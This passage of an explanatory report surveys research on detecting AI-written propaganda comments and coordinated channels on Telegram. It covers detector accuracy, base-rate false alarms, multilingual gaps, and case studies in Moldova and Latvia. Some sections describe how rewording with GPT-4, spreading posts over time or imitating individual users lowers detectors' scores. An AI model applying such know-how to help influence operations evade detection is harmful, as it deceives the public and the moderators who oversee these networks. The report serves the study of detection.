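| Separate results added up | 96.5% | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Message and reply together | 97.4% | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Human moderators | 86.0% | 81.2% | not tested |

On familiar subjects, the detector worked almost as well when it read only the reply as when it also read the message being answered. The message mattered more when the subject or the network was new. In one exchange, a user asked ironically what Putin's birthday had to do with anything, and a propaganda account replied by wishing Putin a happy birthday. The reply alone looked like an ordinary greeting, but the detector caught the mismatch between the reply and the question. When another account sent birthday wishes in reply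 to a sincere birthday message, the detector missed it, as would a person who saw only that exchange.

The pro-Ukrainian network had 53 accounts and about 2,700 messages, aimed at Russian speakers. The accounts had invented nicknames, hid their usernames and liked each other's comments. They were active for a day or two, went quiet for several weeks and then returned. They behaved differently from the pro-Russian accounts, but the detector still recognised most of them, probably because their replies were also poorly connected to the messages they answered.

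### Is the detector better than a human moderator?

EPFL's *First propaganda detection mechanism for Telegram*, the university's summary of the study, reports that the detector had a hit rate of 97.6%, 11.6 points better than a human, though the paper's own results table gives 97.4%. The human and detector figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of propaganda messages that moderators deleted in RT, Nexta and Shtefanov, three channels that removed propaganda aggressively. The researchers found these deletions by comparing comments they had captured live with a later copy of the same channels. The detector's figure also includes ordinary messages that it correctly left alone. Nobody knows how many ordinary messages the moderators deleted by mistake.

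The moderators may also have seen some propaganda and decided to leave it. But the comparison favors human moderators in one way, because the researchers picked channels that made a real effort to moderate. Shtefanov's moderators said they checked every message. In the other channels where the researchers found propaganda, moderators deleted between 20% and 64% of it.

The detector's clearest advantage is speed. It took a quarter of a second per message on an ordinary processor, while the researchers took one to three seconds to label a message by hand. Readers seem to have trouble spotting propaganda accounts, whose messages received 0.42 replies on average, almost the same as the 0.43 for ordinary users' messages.

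### What happened when GPT-4 reworded the propaganda?

In the 2025 version of the study, Kireev and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make 1,000 test messages shorter, more informal and more like what a normal person would write. The detector's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 95.7%, and the accuracy of a detector that read only the replies fell further, from 97.2% to 92.8%. A milder rewrite that kept the original length had no effect.

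This is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence about today's bots. GPT-4 saw only the old reply, not the message that the reply was supposed to answer, so the reworded text fit that message as poorly as the original. The Bad Grammar and Moldovan operators had their models write comments for particular posts, which removes much of the mismatch, except in absurd cases like the comments about the rain in Comrat.

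### Why half of the flagged accounts can be real people

Accuracy in a test that is half propaganda says little about how many flagged accounts are fake in a real channel, where most people are genuine. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of bots, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of real people alone. Suppose also that 5% of a channel's 10,000 commenters are bots:

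- There are 500 bots, and the detector flags 475 of them.
- There are 9,500 real people, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, which is also 475.
- It flags 950 accounts in total, so only half of the flagged accounts are bots.

In general, if b is the share of accounts that are bots, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots is:

(sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

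The result changes greatly with b, even though the detector stays the same:

| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Real people flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 2.2% | 209 | 489 | 30% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 67% | 6,365 | 165 | 97% |

Kireev and colleagues found that propaganda accounts made up 2.2% of accounts in their data. Komersant reported a claim by the Ukrainian official Andriy Kovalenko that bot farms write more than 67% of comments under the largest Ukrainian channels. If two-thirds of the accounts were also fake, almost every flag would be correct, whereas at 2.2%, seven out of ten flags would be wrong.

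The same problem affects the EPFL detector. Propaganda made up 1.8% of the messages the researchers collected live. If the detector misclassified 2.6% of propaganda messages and 2.6% of ordinary ones, it would flag about 430 out of every 10,000 messages, and only 175 of those would be propaganda. In Readovka, the busiest channel in the study, it would have flagged about 21,000 ordinary comments in two months, or 350 a day. The real number could be higher or lower if the detector makes one kind of mistake more often than the other.

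Moderators can reduce these errors by waiting for a second suspicious message. In the example with 5% bots, requiring two flags would catch 451 bots and only 24 real people if the detector's mistakes were random. They aren't, because someone who really does admire Putin and writes stiffly may be flagged every time. A more cautious approach is to use the detector to select accounts for a person to check, so the moderator reads the comments of 950 accounts instead of 10,000.

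### Why researchers can't be sure of their test data

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need ground truth, which is reliable knowledge of which accounts are fake, obtained without using the signs the detector relies on. On some platforms they can use the company's lists of removed accounts, although these leave out fake accounts the company missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that Telegram publishes no such data, so researchers have to label accounts themselves.

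In *A Telegram Dataset of Propaganda and its Moderation* (2025), by Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, two native Russian speakers read the comments in the Rudoi channel, whose moderators deleted little. They labelled an account as propaganda only if it had a random-looking or Western username and its replies didn't fit the conversation, and their labels agreed closely. The researchers then searched the other channels for exact copies of the accounts' longer messages, checked the accounts that had posted them, and repeated the search with those accounts' messages until they found no more.

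The search found the same set of accounts even when the researchers started with only 5% of their hand-labelled accounts. But it could find only accounts that copied texts from this network. An account that wrote a new and relevant reply each time would have gone into the test data as an ordinary user. The researchers would then have scored the detector as correct for missing that account and wrong for catching it.

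The researchers discovered the pro-Ukrainian network while looking through the detector's apparent false alarms. This network had not been active in the channel they labelled by hand, and it didn't copy texts from the pro-Russian network.

The detector also uses a sign that the labellers had used, which is a reply that connects poorly to the message it answers. Its 97.4% therefore measures how well it recognises accounts like those the labellers had already identified. Kireev and colleagues do not claim to know how common propaganda is on Telegram as a whole. Telegram's keyword search is poor, so they had to choose channels in advance, and they mostly chose ones where they had already seen propaganda.

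The study of occupied Ukraine has a similar limit, because DFRLab and OpenMinds chose accounts partly for posting a lot and repeating themselves. Their finding about posting times is more reliable, since they did not list timing among their selection criteria. If even these careless networks could imitate people's daily routine, more careful ones surely can.

Some of the best-known cases were also detected because the operators were careless. The accounts that Graphika found had published their prompts, and Bad Grammar's English was poor. A network with competent editors, a modest volume of posts and separate accounts for each country might be working in the same channels without appearing in any dataset.

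A fairer test would use accounts that investigators had identified by other means. OpenAI could match Telegram comments with text its models had produced for the Bad Grammar operation, regardless of how the comments looked. Researchers could run detectors on those comments and count how many they caught. The sample would be small and limited to operators who used OpenAI's models, but the detectors' developers would have had no part in choosing it.

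### Planting campaigns to test the detectors

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis invented the campaigns themselves, so they knew exactly which channels were part of the campaigns. They added these to real Telegram data on their own computers and then to a simulation of Telegram. They posted nothing on Telegram itself, and the stories were fictional, such as one about a relief group diverting aid convoys.

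The real data consisted of 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels in English and Russian between March and August 2025, many of them about the wars in Gaza and Iran. The researchers started with six channels, followed their forwards to find others, and then searched for channels from underrepresented sides.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. As cover, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel in the style of a real one. In most campaigns, each channel also published four posts a day promoting an invented story. The researchers varied whether the channels copied the story or reworded it, whether they posted at the same time or over six hours, and whether they included a link. They made 20 versions of the campaign and generated each three times.

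The researchers tested five detectors. Four counted matching posts for each pair of channels: identical texts or the same link within an hour, and similar wording or similar meaning within six hours. The fifth looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute periods more often than chance would predict. The researchers adjusted the counts for how much each channel posted, because large news channels inevitably publish many similar reports.

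The table shows scores for three kinds of ten-channel campaign without links. A score of 1 means the detector ranked every campaign channel above every real channel, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Copied text, posted within five minutes | Reworded text, spread over six hours | Vague story in each channel's own style, once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
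| Same link | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Posting at the same time | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Similar wording | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The search for identical texts failed when posts were reworded, and the search for simultaneous posts failed when they were spread over six hours. The link detector scored 1.00 when the campaign used a shared link, so an operator could evade it by leaving the link out. Comparing the meanings of posts worked much better and found every campaign that promoted its story four times a day, including those that mixed English and Russian.

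The detector struggled when each channel promoted a vague story only once a day. Despite its score of 0.87, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from the campaign. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, the detector would also have flagged 16.6% of the real channels, or about 32, so only one in five flagged channels would have belonged to the campaign.

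These false alarms affected some political groups more than others. The detector flagged 30% of the channels on "alternative" geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran and 16% of the pro-Russian ones, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The comparison of wording had a different bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war in June 2025. Channels that repeat the same news agencies look coordinated even when they are not.

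### Why the detectors failed inside the simulation

For the second test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis used simulated channels that could react to a campaign. The language model played 100 of the 104 channels meant for it, because the other four had no earlier posts for it to learn from. Every simulated hour, the model received recent posts from the 20 official channels and from each channel's usual sources, and chose what to write or forward.

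The researchers set the number of posts and forwards from each channel's past behaviour because the model didn't reliably follow instructions about rates. Small changes to the prompt moved the share of forwards between 2% and 24%, when the real figure was about 10%. The researchers built the simulation from data for March to May and compared its output with what the real channels did from June to August.

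The simulated channels reacted to the Iran–Israel war without being told to. Over the summer, their daily number of posts about Gaza and Iran had a correlation of 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war, those posts rose to 2.2 times their usual level, versus 10.6 times in the real channels. The simulated channels also wrote about the conflict twice as often as the real ones.

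When the researchers added reworded campaigns to the simulation, every detector failed. The comparison of meanings, which had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data, scored about 0.6. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, it flagged more than half of the 120 others. The campaign channels were harder to find partly because they published more cover posts than in the real data, but the main cause was the similarity of the background channels. By the detector's measure, the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, because one model had written their posts in response to the same news.

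This is a warning for anyone who tests detectors in a simulation. It may also matter on Telegram if more ordinary channels let language models rewrite the news, because those channels would sound more alike and an operation's channels would be harder to pick out. The effect would probably be smaller than in *TeleTwin*, since owners use different models and many would still write their own posts.

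The simulation also produced a kind of error that a test on recorded data can't show. When some of the simulated channels could read a campaign's posts, 15 channels outside the campaign began repeating its story in their own words, and the comparison of meanings wrongly flagged 11 of them as members. A detector that compares only content can't separate an operation's channels from the channels it has persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest also examining each account's history, its place in the network over time, and which channel influenced which.

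## Why is detection weaker outside English, and which countries go unwatched?

Most detectors of machine-written text are developed first for English and lose accuracy in other languages. Kireev and colleagues could train their detector on Russian because two native speakers had labelled Russian comments by hand. Better software would solve only part of the problem, because investigators also have to choose which channels to examine. On Telegram, most have started with Russia, Ukraine or Moldova.

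### How much accuracy do detectors lose?

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) is one of the broadest tests of detecting machine-written text in social media posts. It uses about 58,000 human posts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, all written before 2022. Seven language models reworded each post three times in a row, and the last version served as the machine-written text.

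In one experiment, the researchers trained detectors on Telegram posts in a single language and tested them on posts in others. The table gives the average score of seven detectors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Language of the test posts | Trained on English | Trained on Russian | Trained on English, Spanish and Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
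| Romanian | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Spanish | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Russian | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ukrainian | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Arabic | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

When a detector trained on English has to tell which of two posts is machine-written, it picks the wrong one 4 times in 100 in English and 19 times in 100 in Ukrainian. Training on three languages recovers much of the lost accuracy, even in Arabic and Chinese, which were not among the three. The researchers kept the total amount of training text the same, so the improvement came from the variety of languages.

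Distance from English explains only part of the pattern. The English-trained detectors scored 0.97 on Hungarian, which is unrelated to English, but only 0.78 on Catalan. Some detectors that need no training also did unusually well on Hungarian. Perhaps the seven models wrote less natural Hungarian, which made their text easier to detect.

When the researchers trained detectors on all the available languages at once, the best one scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in each language. The gap is therefore largely due to a shortage of suitable training texts. The best ready-made detector scored only 0.76 across all languages, and three scored below 0.5.

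Longer texts show a similar pattern. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested news, novels, academic writing and other texts in eight languages, including Russian and Arabic. Trained detectors beat methods that rely on general statistics, but their performance dropped more when the language was new to them. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that two of the best-known statistical methods largely fail on Cyrillic, Arabic, Greek and Chinese text, because the underlying language models split words in those scripts into more fragments and estimate their probability less reliably.

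Detection is weakest in languages with little digital text. In *BLUFF*, Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026) compared detectors of false and machine-written content across 79 languages. The detectors' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was up to 25.3% lower in languages with few digital resources. The researchers note that detectors are usually built on multilingual models trained mostly on a handful of large languages. They also had 19 models generate news in 71 languages, so an operator can already write in far more languages than most detectors have been trained or tested on.

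Training detectors on local languages helps in smaller languages too. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) found that detectors trained on Central European languages were the most accurate in those languages and the hardest to fool. But this training requires a collection of texts in each language, and MultiSocial has none in French, Persian, Hindi, Amharic or Burmese. *IndicDetect* (2026) covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

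### When a detector accuses nearly everyone

Detectors can also flag human writing as AI-generated. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five popular English-trained detectors on 3,811 Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT's release. One flagged 81.4% of these human-written passages as AI-written. Another flagged none, but it also failed to detect any machine-written text.

Ozaman then reset each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of human passages. None of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written ones, so they were useless at any setting a moderator could accept. Text length also affected the detectors differently. When human passages were cut to their first 50 words, the first detector flagged only 14.2% of them, while another flagged 87.6%, up from 25.5% at full length. A channel owner therefore can't tell from tests on longer texts how many genuine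 comments a detector would flag.

Buying a commercial tool may not solve the problem. As of October 2026, Turnitin's AI detector, which universities use to check student work, supported seven languages: English, Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Dutch, German and Turkish. It did not support Russian, Ukrainian or Romanian, the languages of many of the Telegram operations documented so far.

### Short comments and more realistic fakes

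AI-generated comments are harder to detect than articles because they are shorter. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on Telegram and Reddit posts in 17 languages. The best detector scored 0.92 on posts under 50 characters and 0.99 on posts over 150, while one trained on MultiSocial scored 0.63 and 0.79. The bot comments that DFRLab and OpenMinds studied in occupied Ukraine averaged 120 characters, between those two ranges.

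Short human texts can cause false alarms as well. Ozaman trained a detector on Kazakh that flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages, but 24.4% when he cut the passages to their first 50 words. A 120-character comment is even shorter, at about twenty words. The detector had apparently learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI because the machine-written texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones.

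Trokhymovych and colleagues also made their fake posts more realistic than reworded ones. They sampled users who had joined at least 15 discussions and used a language model to describe each person's interests and opinions from earlier conversations. Another model then wrote the reply that this person might have left in a real discussion, at about the same length. In half of the conditions, they also gave the model five similar discussions the person had joined, which made its replies harder to detect.

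The MultiSocial detector scored 0.97 on posts from its own dataset but 0.70 on these imitations. That drop is larger than any in the table above, so a new way of producing text may lower a detector's score more than a new language does.

The same detector also no longer did better in English, scoring 0.66 on English imitations, 0.75 on Ukrainian ones, 0.76 on Persian and 0.78 on Arabic. The detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on their own data scored 0.98 in English and Russian, 0.97 in Ukrainian, 0.95 in Arabic and 0.93 in Persian. Only Chinese, at 0.73, was far behind.

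Those scores come from imitations the researchers made themselves. When they tested their detectors on real AI-run accounts from Twitter, the scores for single posts fell to between 0.71 and 0.72. The MultiSocial detector got 0.58. Researchers had identified these English-language accounts from 2023 through posts that revealed the use of AI, such as a chatbot's refusal. Today's bots are probably harder to catch. Trokhymovych and colleagues had no comparable set of confirmed bots in Russian, Ukrainian or Persian, so they couldn't check their high scores in those languages the same way.

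Judging a whole account works much better than judging one post. When scores were averaged across all of an account's posts, the best detector reached 0.99 on the real bots, and twenty posts were enough for about 0.97. The Moldovan bots averaged 135 comments each, so this approach should suit them. It would help less against accounts that comment only once or twice.

### Mixed languages and translated text

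Many people on Telegram mix languages. Ukrainians may use surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and Kazakhs may switch between Kazakh and Russian in one message. The benchmarks contain little of this writing because their makers need to know which language each post is in. Macko and colleagues ran four language identification programs and kept a post only if enough of them agreed. Trokhymovych and colleagues dropped posts whose language their software couldn't determine, as well as pairs whose human and machine texts seemed to be in different languages. Both choices make the scores easier to interpret, but they probably remove much of the surzhyk.

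Software has trouble recognising when a message mixes languages. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) describes a simple rule that looked for Kazakh and Russian letters in the same message and flagged 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages as mixed. After checking them by hand, the researchers kept 460. The rule had mistaken ordinary Kazakh full of Russian loanwords for switching between languages. A program that makes this mistake may send a comment to the wrong detector.

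Language models have trouble with mixed writing too, which could sometimes help detection. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) reports that models often put Devanagari script into mixed Hindi-English messages, which people usually type in Latin letters, and that they tended to write bookish Bengali. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) found that two model families answered questions in Ukrainian about dishes less well when surzhyk had left the dishes without a standard name in the training text. If models write clean Ukrainian while many residents write surzhyk, the contrast may expose a bot, but it may also cause a detector to flag people who write carefully.

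Kazakhstan is officially moving from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet. Ozaman found that every detector failed on machine-written Kazakh in the new alphabet unless software converted the letters first.

Translation matters more than free generation in the operations documented so far, since the thirty-nine Moldovan channels apparently adapted Russian texts into Romanian. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a Russian-language benchmark in which detectors recognised freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine-translated text with only 62%. Different models produced the two kinds of text, so translation may not account for the whole difference.

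Kirichenko's experiment kept the model and topic the same and changed only the wording of the task. Scores on four measures of how machine-like a text is all changed, three in one direction and one in the other. In another test, changing only a text's formatting turned a confident verdict of "machine" into "human". A score from a single tool is therefore weak evidence that a Russian channel is AI-written.

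### Tools built for Telegram in Ukraine

Most work on Ukrainian and Russian posts tries to detect false or manipulative content, not who or what wrote it. *Russo-Ukrainian war disinformation detection in suspicious Telegram channels* (Bazdyrev, 2025) used human ratings of about 1,500 posts from 56 channels, on a scale from 1 (probably fine) to 3 (certainly disinformation). Bazdyrev first trained a multilingual model on 250,000 more posts from the same channels to teach it the vocabulary of the war, then trained it on the rated posts.

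Extra training on local text helped more than using a stronger general model. On the final test, Bazdyrev's model scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight, compared with 0.42 for the same model without the extra training and 0.38 for GPT-4. But Bazdyrev's model had scored 0.62 on posts from July 2023, the month it was trained on, and the final test used posts from September. The news had changed in those two months, so a detector like this needs constant retraining by people who follow the war.

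Training on these ratings can also teach a detector to treat an awkward subject as disinformation. The guide for raters suggested the highest level of suspicion for videos of mobilisation in Ukraine, and for footage of attacks if the post mentioned Western weapons. There had been fakes on both subjects, but genuine videos of mobilisation exist too.

In *Hidden Persuasion*, Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) describe their entry in a competition to find manipulative passages in posts aimed at Ukrainian Telegram users, which came second in one task and third in another. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) combines the wording of posts with a map of who forwards whom, partly because research on misinformation still concentrates on English and on X. Forwards look the same in every language, so the map needs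 less translation, but someone still has to choose the channels by hand.

### Where has anyone found AI on Telegram?

The documented cases cluster in a few languages, and the evidence in the table weakens from top to bottom.

| Language or audience | What investigators have found | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | Comments in Russia, Moldova and occupied Ukraine; a post on Rybar's main channel | Strong for Bad Grammar and Rybar, whose texts OpenAI matched to its own models |
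| English | Comments by Bad Grammar, Rybar's user and the "OrdinAIry People" accounts | Strong; OpenAI matched texts, and some accounts published their prompts |
| German | Posts in "Nachhall von Helgoland" and "Lahme Ente" | Strong; OpenAI matched texts |
| Romanian | Some of the Moldovan bots; the thirty-nine regional channels | Moderate; researchers inferred the AI from the writing |
| Ukrainian | Bot comments in Ukrainian channels | Moderate for the bots, weaker for how much AI they used |
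| French, Polish and Turkish | Channels aimed at France, Poland and Turkey by the Burke Institute's operators | AI made the logos, but the author of the posts is unknown |
| Spanish and African French | A Rybar text on a Spanish-language website; the "Stop News" videos | Strong for the AI, but the material appeared elsewhere than on Telegram |
| Arabic | Arabic versions of Russian channels | Good for the channels, weak for the AI |

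The Arabic channels deserve more attention. *A Data Driven Analysis*, Martinescu and Dima's study for the Foreign Policy Centre in Britain, examined online discussion before Moldova's 2025 election. It found that Russian-linked channels had spin-offs with nearly identical content in Romanian, French, German and English, and that other Russian channels had produced clusters of posts in Japanese and Arabic. A language model could now fix the kind of errors that filled the Info Defense network's Arabic, but no published evidence shows how widely these operators use one in Arabic.

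Persian is a different case, because Iran runs influence operations of its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian operation called "Bogus Bylines" that planted articles and mass-produced comments. It relied on invented journalists, as Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) also reports. Antoniuk counted seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. The case shows that Iranian operators use AI to reach foreign audiences, but not what they do in Persian-language channels, where they would be addressing their own citizens.

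Amharic, Burmese and Hindi don't appear in the table, but covert campaigns in Ethiopia, Myanmar or India may still use AI. The largest comment studies took their channels from occupied Ukraine, Moldova and Russia, so they were very unlikely to find a network that wrote only in Amharic. Even *TeleTwin*, whose data deal largely with the wars in Gaza and Iran, used channels in English and Russian. It is unclear whether anyone has searched Telegram systematically for AI-run accounts in Amharic or Burmese, and local researchers may have found cases that international reports don't mention.

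### What people who know Moldova noticed

Moldova is one of the better-watched countries, partly because local organisations read the channels every day. The Centre for Independent Journalism (CJI) followed 70 channels during the last two weeks of the 2025 election campaign. CJI's *The last days of the campaign and election day saw Telegram inundated* lists the false stories, the channels that carried them and the number of views. Forty of the 70 channels had no named owner, including the largest, "Приднестровец" ("The Transnistrian"), with 73,108 subscribers.

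One story on the eve of the vote claimed that officials at a polling station in Milan had orders to deliver at least 87% of the votes to the governing party. Four channels posted it at 9:02 p.m., and two others followed. Software could have detected the simultaneous posts. It would have been less likely to catch a falsified interview excerpt attributed to an official in Gagauzia, or to identify "Dikgazete", the Turkish outlet behind another story of fraud, as a regular source of dubious exclusives on Moldovan Telegram.

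CJI's readers also noticed that the stories contradicted one another. Channels claimed both that Moldovans abroad had stayed away from the polls and that officials were inventing votes for them. CJI inferred that the channels aimed less to promote a candidate than to discredit the election. Someone who sees one translated post at a time could easily miss the contradiction.

The eight main stories got about 430,000 views in total, in a country of roughly 3 million people. Many of those views must have come from the same readers, because the same channels carried several of the stories. CJI studied the posts and OpenMinds counted the bots in the comments, so neither would have seen the whole campaign alone.

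### Latvia's angry residents

After Latvia banned Russian state television, Telegram became one of the main outlets for Kremlin messages there. For *From Russia with “Russophobia”*, an investigation published in The Insider in September 2026, Mikhaylova, Petrova and Obrosova (2026) collected 353,000 posts from 72 of the country's political and social channels, starting in January 2025, and traced the sources of the channels' 93,000 reposts. Russian state media, government channels and pro-war bloggers supplied 43.7% of the reposts, and another 30.3% came from within the 72 channels.

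The reporters found that none of the people behind the five largest channels had lived in Latvia in recent years. Some had gone to Russia and others to Belarus, but they presented themselves as outraged Latvian citizens. The largest channel, with about 30,000 subscribers, belongs to Aleksejs Rosļikovs, a former member of parliament who left for Belarus in the spring of 2026 and says he plans to run again.

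AI detection would not have revealed any of this, because a person in Minsk can write posts by hand and still pretend to live in Riga. All the channels in the investigation publish in Russian, so a monitor who read only Latvian would have missed them.

Some of the investigation's conclusions go further than its evidence. The reporters estimate that Russian propagandists control about a third of Latvia's 221 political and social channels, apparently because they found pro-Kremlin or anti-Ukrainian messages in 65 of them (29%). But a Latvian resident who agrees with Moscow could post the same messages independently. Rosļikovs posts under his own name, so his channel is open propaganda, even if readers may not know where he lives. A caption also gives the 65 channels audiences of 30,000 to 100,000 each, which is hard to reconcile with the largest channel having 30,000 subscribers.

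Still, the method would work in a country for which no good AI detector exists. It requires a list of channels, a record of their reposts and reporters who know which politicians have moved abroad. Ethiopia and Myanmar have journalists with that knowledge, although investigating anonymous channels may be much more dangerous there than in Latvia.

### Who does the looking?

OpenMinds and Graphika sell the kind of analysis they publish. Striking cases are better advertising than searches that find nothing, so studies with negative results are less likely to appear. The companies' choice of countries probably also reflects what clients and partners want to know. These incentives don't make their findings false. OpenMinds worked with DFRLab on occupied Ukraine, and the comments that both companies quote were public.

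Martinescu and Dima checked their data on Moldova with software from Qriton, a company they both co-founded, as their footnotes disclose. The software flagged about 35 coordinated campaigns. They describe this as validation, but a check by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

Telegram supplied more than 3,000 of the 5,200 items in the researchers' collection, and over 77% of those came from accounts linked to disinformation or from compromised accounts. That percentage doesn't measure how much of Moldovan Telegram comes from such accounts, because the researchers gave particular attention to posts that showed signs of coordination or foreign amplification.

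OpenAI can spot an operator writing in any language, even for a channel as small as "Nachhall von Helgoland", which an outside researcher would have had little reason to open. But it sees only people who use its own models, and it decides which cases to publish. Iran and China have used freely available models, which OpenAI can't monitor, to automate fake accounts, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The investigation also found that groups linked to Israel had used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, to run influence campaigns. The summary covers social media in general, so it doesn't add a Telegram case, but it shows that Russia is far from the only user of these methods.

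Some known operations have also served private clients. OpenAI traced "Stop News" to what seemed to be a marketing company, and "Trolling Stone" defended a man accused of leading a cult. Commercial operators may be easier to miss than states, because few governments or think tanks pay anyone to look for them.

Ukrainian agencies know Russian operations better than almost anyone and may have intelligence that nobody else can get. But Ukraine is at war with Russia and benefits from showing how much Russia interferes. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, which supplied both the 67% estimate of bot comments and the data behind the 1.39 billion views, has far more reason to publicise Russian networks than Ukrainian ones.

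Ukrainian journalists have been more willing to report on manipulation from their own side. The YouTube study for Texty counted bots that mocked Putin, and the Institute of Mass Information reported on paid smears in Ukraine's own popular channels. But Kireev and colleagues found the clearest pro-Ukrainian bot network on Telegram by accident, while checking their detector's apparent false alarms.

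## What does Telegram remove, and what can channel owners do?

Telegram blocks tens of thousands of groups and channels a day, but it has no rule specifically against covert political campaigns. It removes many comment bots, but operators replace them within days. This leaves much of the work to channel owners, who can moderate their comment sections or close them.

### What the rules forbid

Telegram's *Terms of Service* prohibit spamming or scamming people, promoting violence or posting illegal pornography in public channels, and taking part in activities that most countries treat as illegal, such as child abuse and the sale of drugs, firearms and forged documents. These rules don't cover hiding who runs a channel, running many channels that pose as independent, or publishing AI-written text without saying so. The thirty-nine Moldovan channels that posed as local news could have done so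 without breaking them.

Telegram's ban on spam comes closest to covering comment bots. Its *Spam FAQ* describes spammers as people who send unwanted messages to strangers or post spam in groups. Comments that respond to the post above them and contain no links don't seem to fit that description, even if one program wrote thousands of them.

Labelled bots have stricter rules than ordinary user accounts. Telegram forbids their developers to impersonate any organisation without its permission, engage in "social growth manipulation" or get round the company's limits and moderation. These rules don't apply to comment bots, which pose as people and run as ordinary user accounts.

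Two vaguer rules could apply to covert networks. Telegram's *Terms of Service for Content Creators* require channel owners to use the platform "in good faith", and Telegram can close the channels and accounts of those who don't. Telegram could use this rule to remove a covert network, but owners can't tell in advance what would break it, and outsiders can't check whether Telegram applies it evenly. Telegram also warns developers of automated accounts that flooding, spamming or faking subscriber and view counts will lead to a permanent ban, and that it automatically monitors accounts that log in through unofficial apps, according to company documentation quoted by gotd, a project that makes software for connecting to Telegram.

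In February 2026 Telegram banned the collection of its data for developing or running AI systems (Duong, 2026, *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use*), though the rule does not address disclosure. The ban covers all users, and Telegram repeats it in the terms for its API. Read literally, it could apply to software that feeds a channel's posts to a language model and publishes the replies, and also to researchers who train a detector on Telegram comments or have a model sort them by theme. Researchers have more to fear from the rule than an operator with disposable accounts, because they publish their methods under their own names.

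### The published figures

Telegram keeps a running count of the groups and channels it has blocked, with separate totals for child sexual abuse material and terrorism. *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) reports the full-year figures.

| Period | All groups and channels blocked | Child sexual abuse material | Terrorism | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
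| 2025 | 44,085,169 | 952,318 (2.2%) | 236,573 (0.5%) | 42,896,278 (97.3%) |
| 2026, to early September | 24,954,440 | 394,655 (1.6%) | 173,437 (0.7%) | 24,386,348 (97.7%) |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the two published categories. It is probably mostly spam, fraud and illegal trade, but Telegram doesn't break it down. It may also include some influence operations, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

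The table counts only groups and channels, so it leaves out comment bots, which are user accounts. The figures also don't include the size, language or country of the blocked channels, so an empty channel just created by a script counts as much as one with a million readers.

The speed of the blocking suggests that software makes most of the decisions. In the first half of 2026 Telegram blocked 19.136 million groups and channels, or more than one a second, according to Vedomosti's *Telegram заблокировал на 18,6% больше каналов и групп с начала 2026 года* (2026). On 1 January it blocked almost 543,000, the most in one day since the statistics began in December 2023, as www1.ru's *Telegram blocked over 100,000 channels and groups in 24 hours* (2026) reports. Telegram's totals don't include an error rate, so they don't show how many of these groups and channels broke a rule.

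The totals are also a poor guide to whether enforcement is getting stricter. Vedomosti's figure was 18.57% higher than a year earlier, which implies totals of about 16.1 million for the first half of 2025 and about 28 million for the second. Compared with that second half, blocking fell by almost a third in early 2026. It slowed again in the autumn, to about 707,000 in the first nine days of November, according to Kommersant's *Telegram заблокировал свыше 700 тысяч групп и каналов с начала ноября* (2026). Spammers may have created fewer channels, or Telegram may have changed its software, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

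### After Durov's arrest

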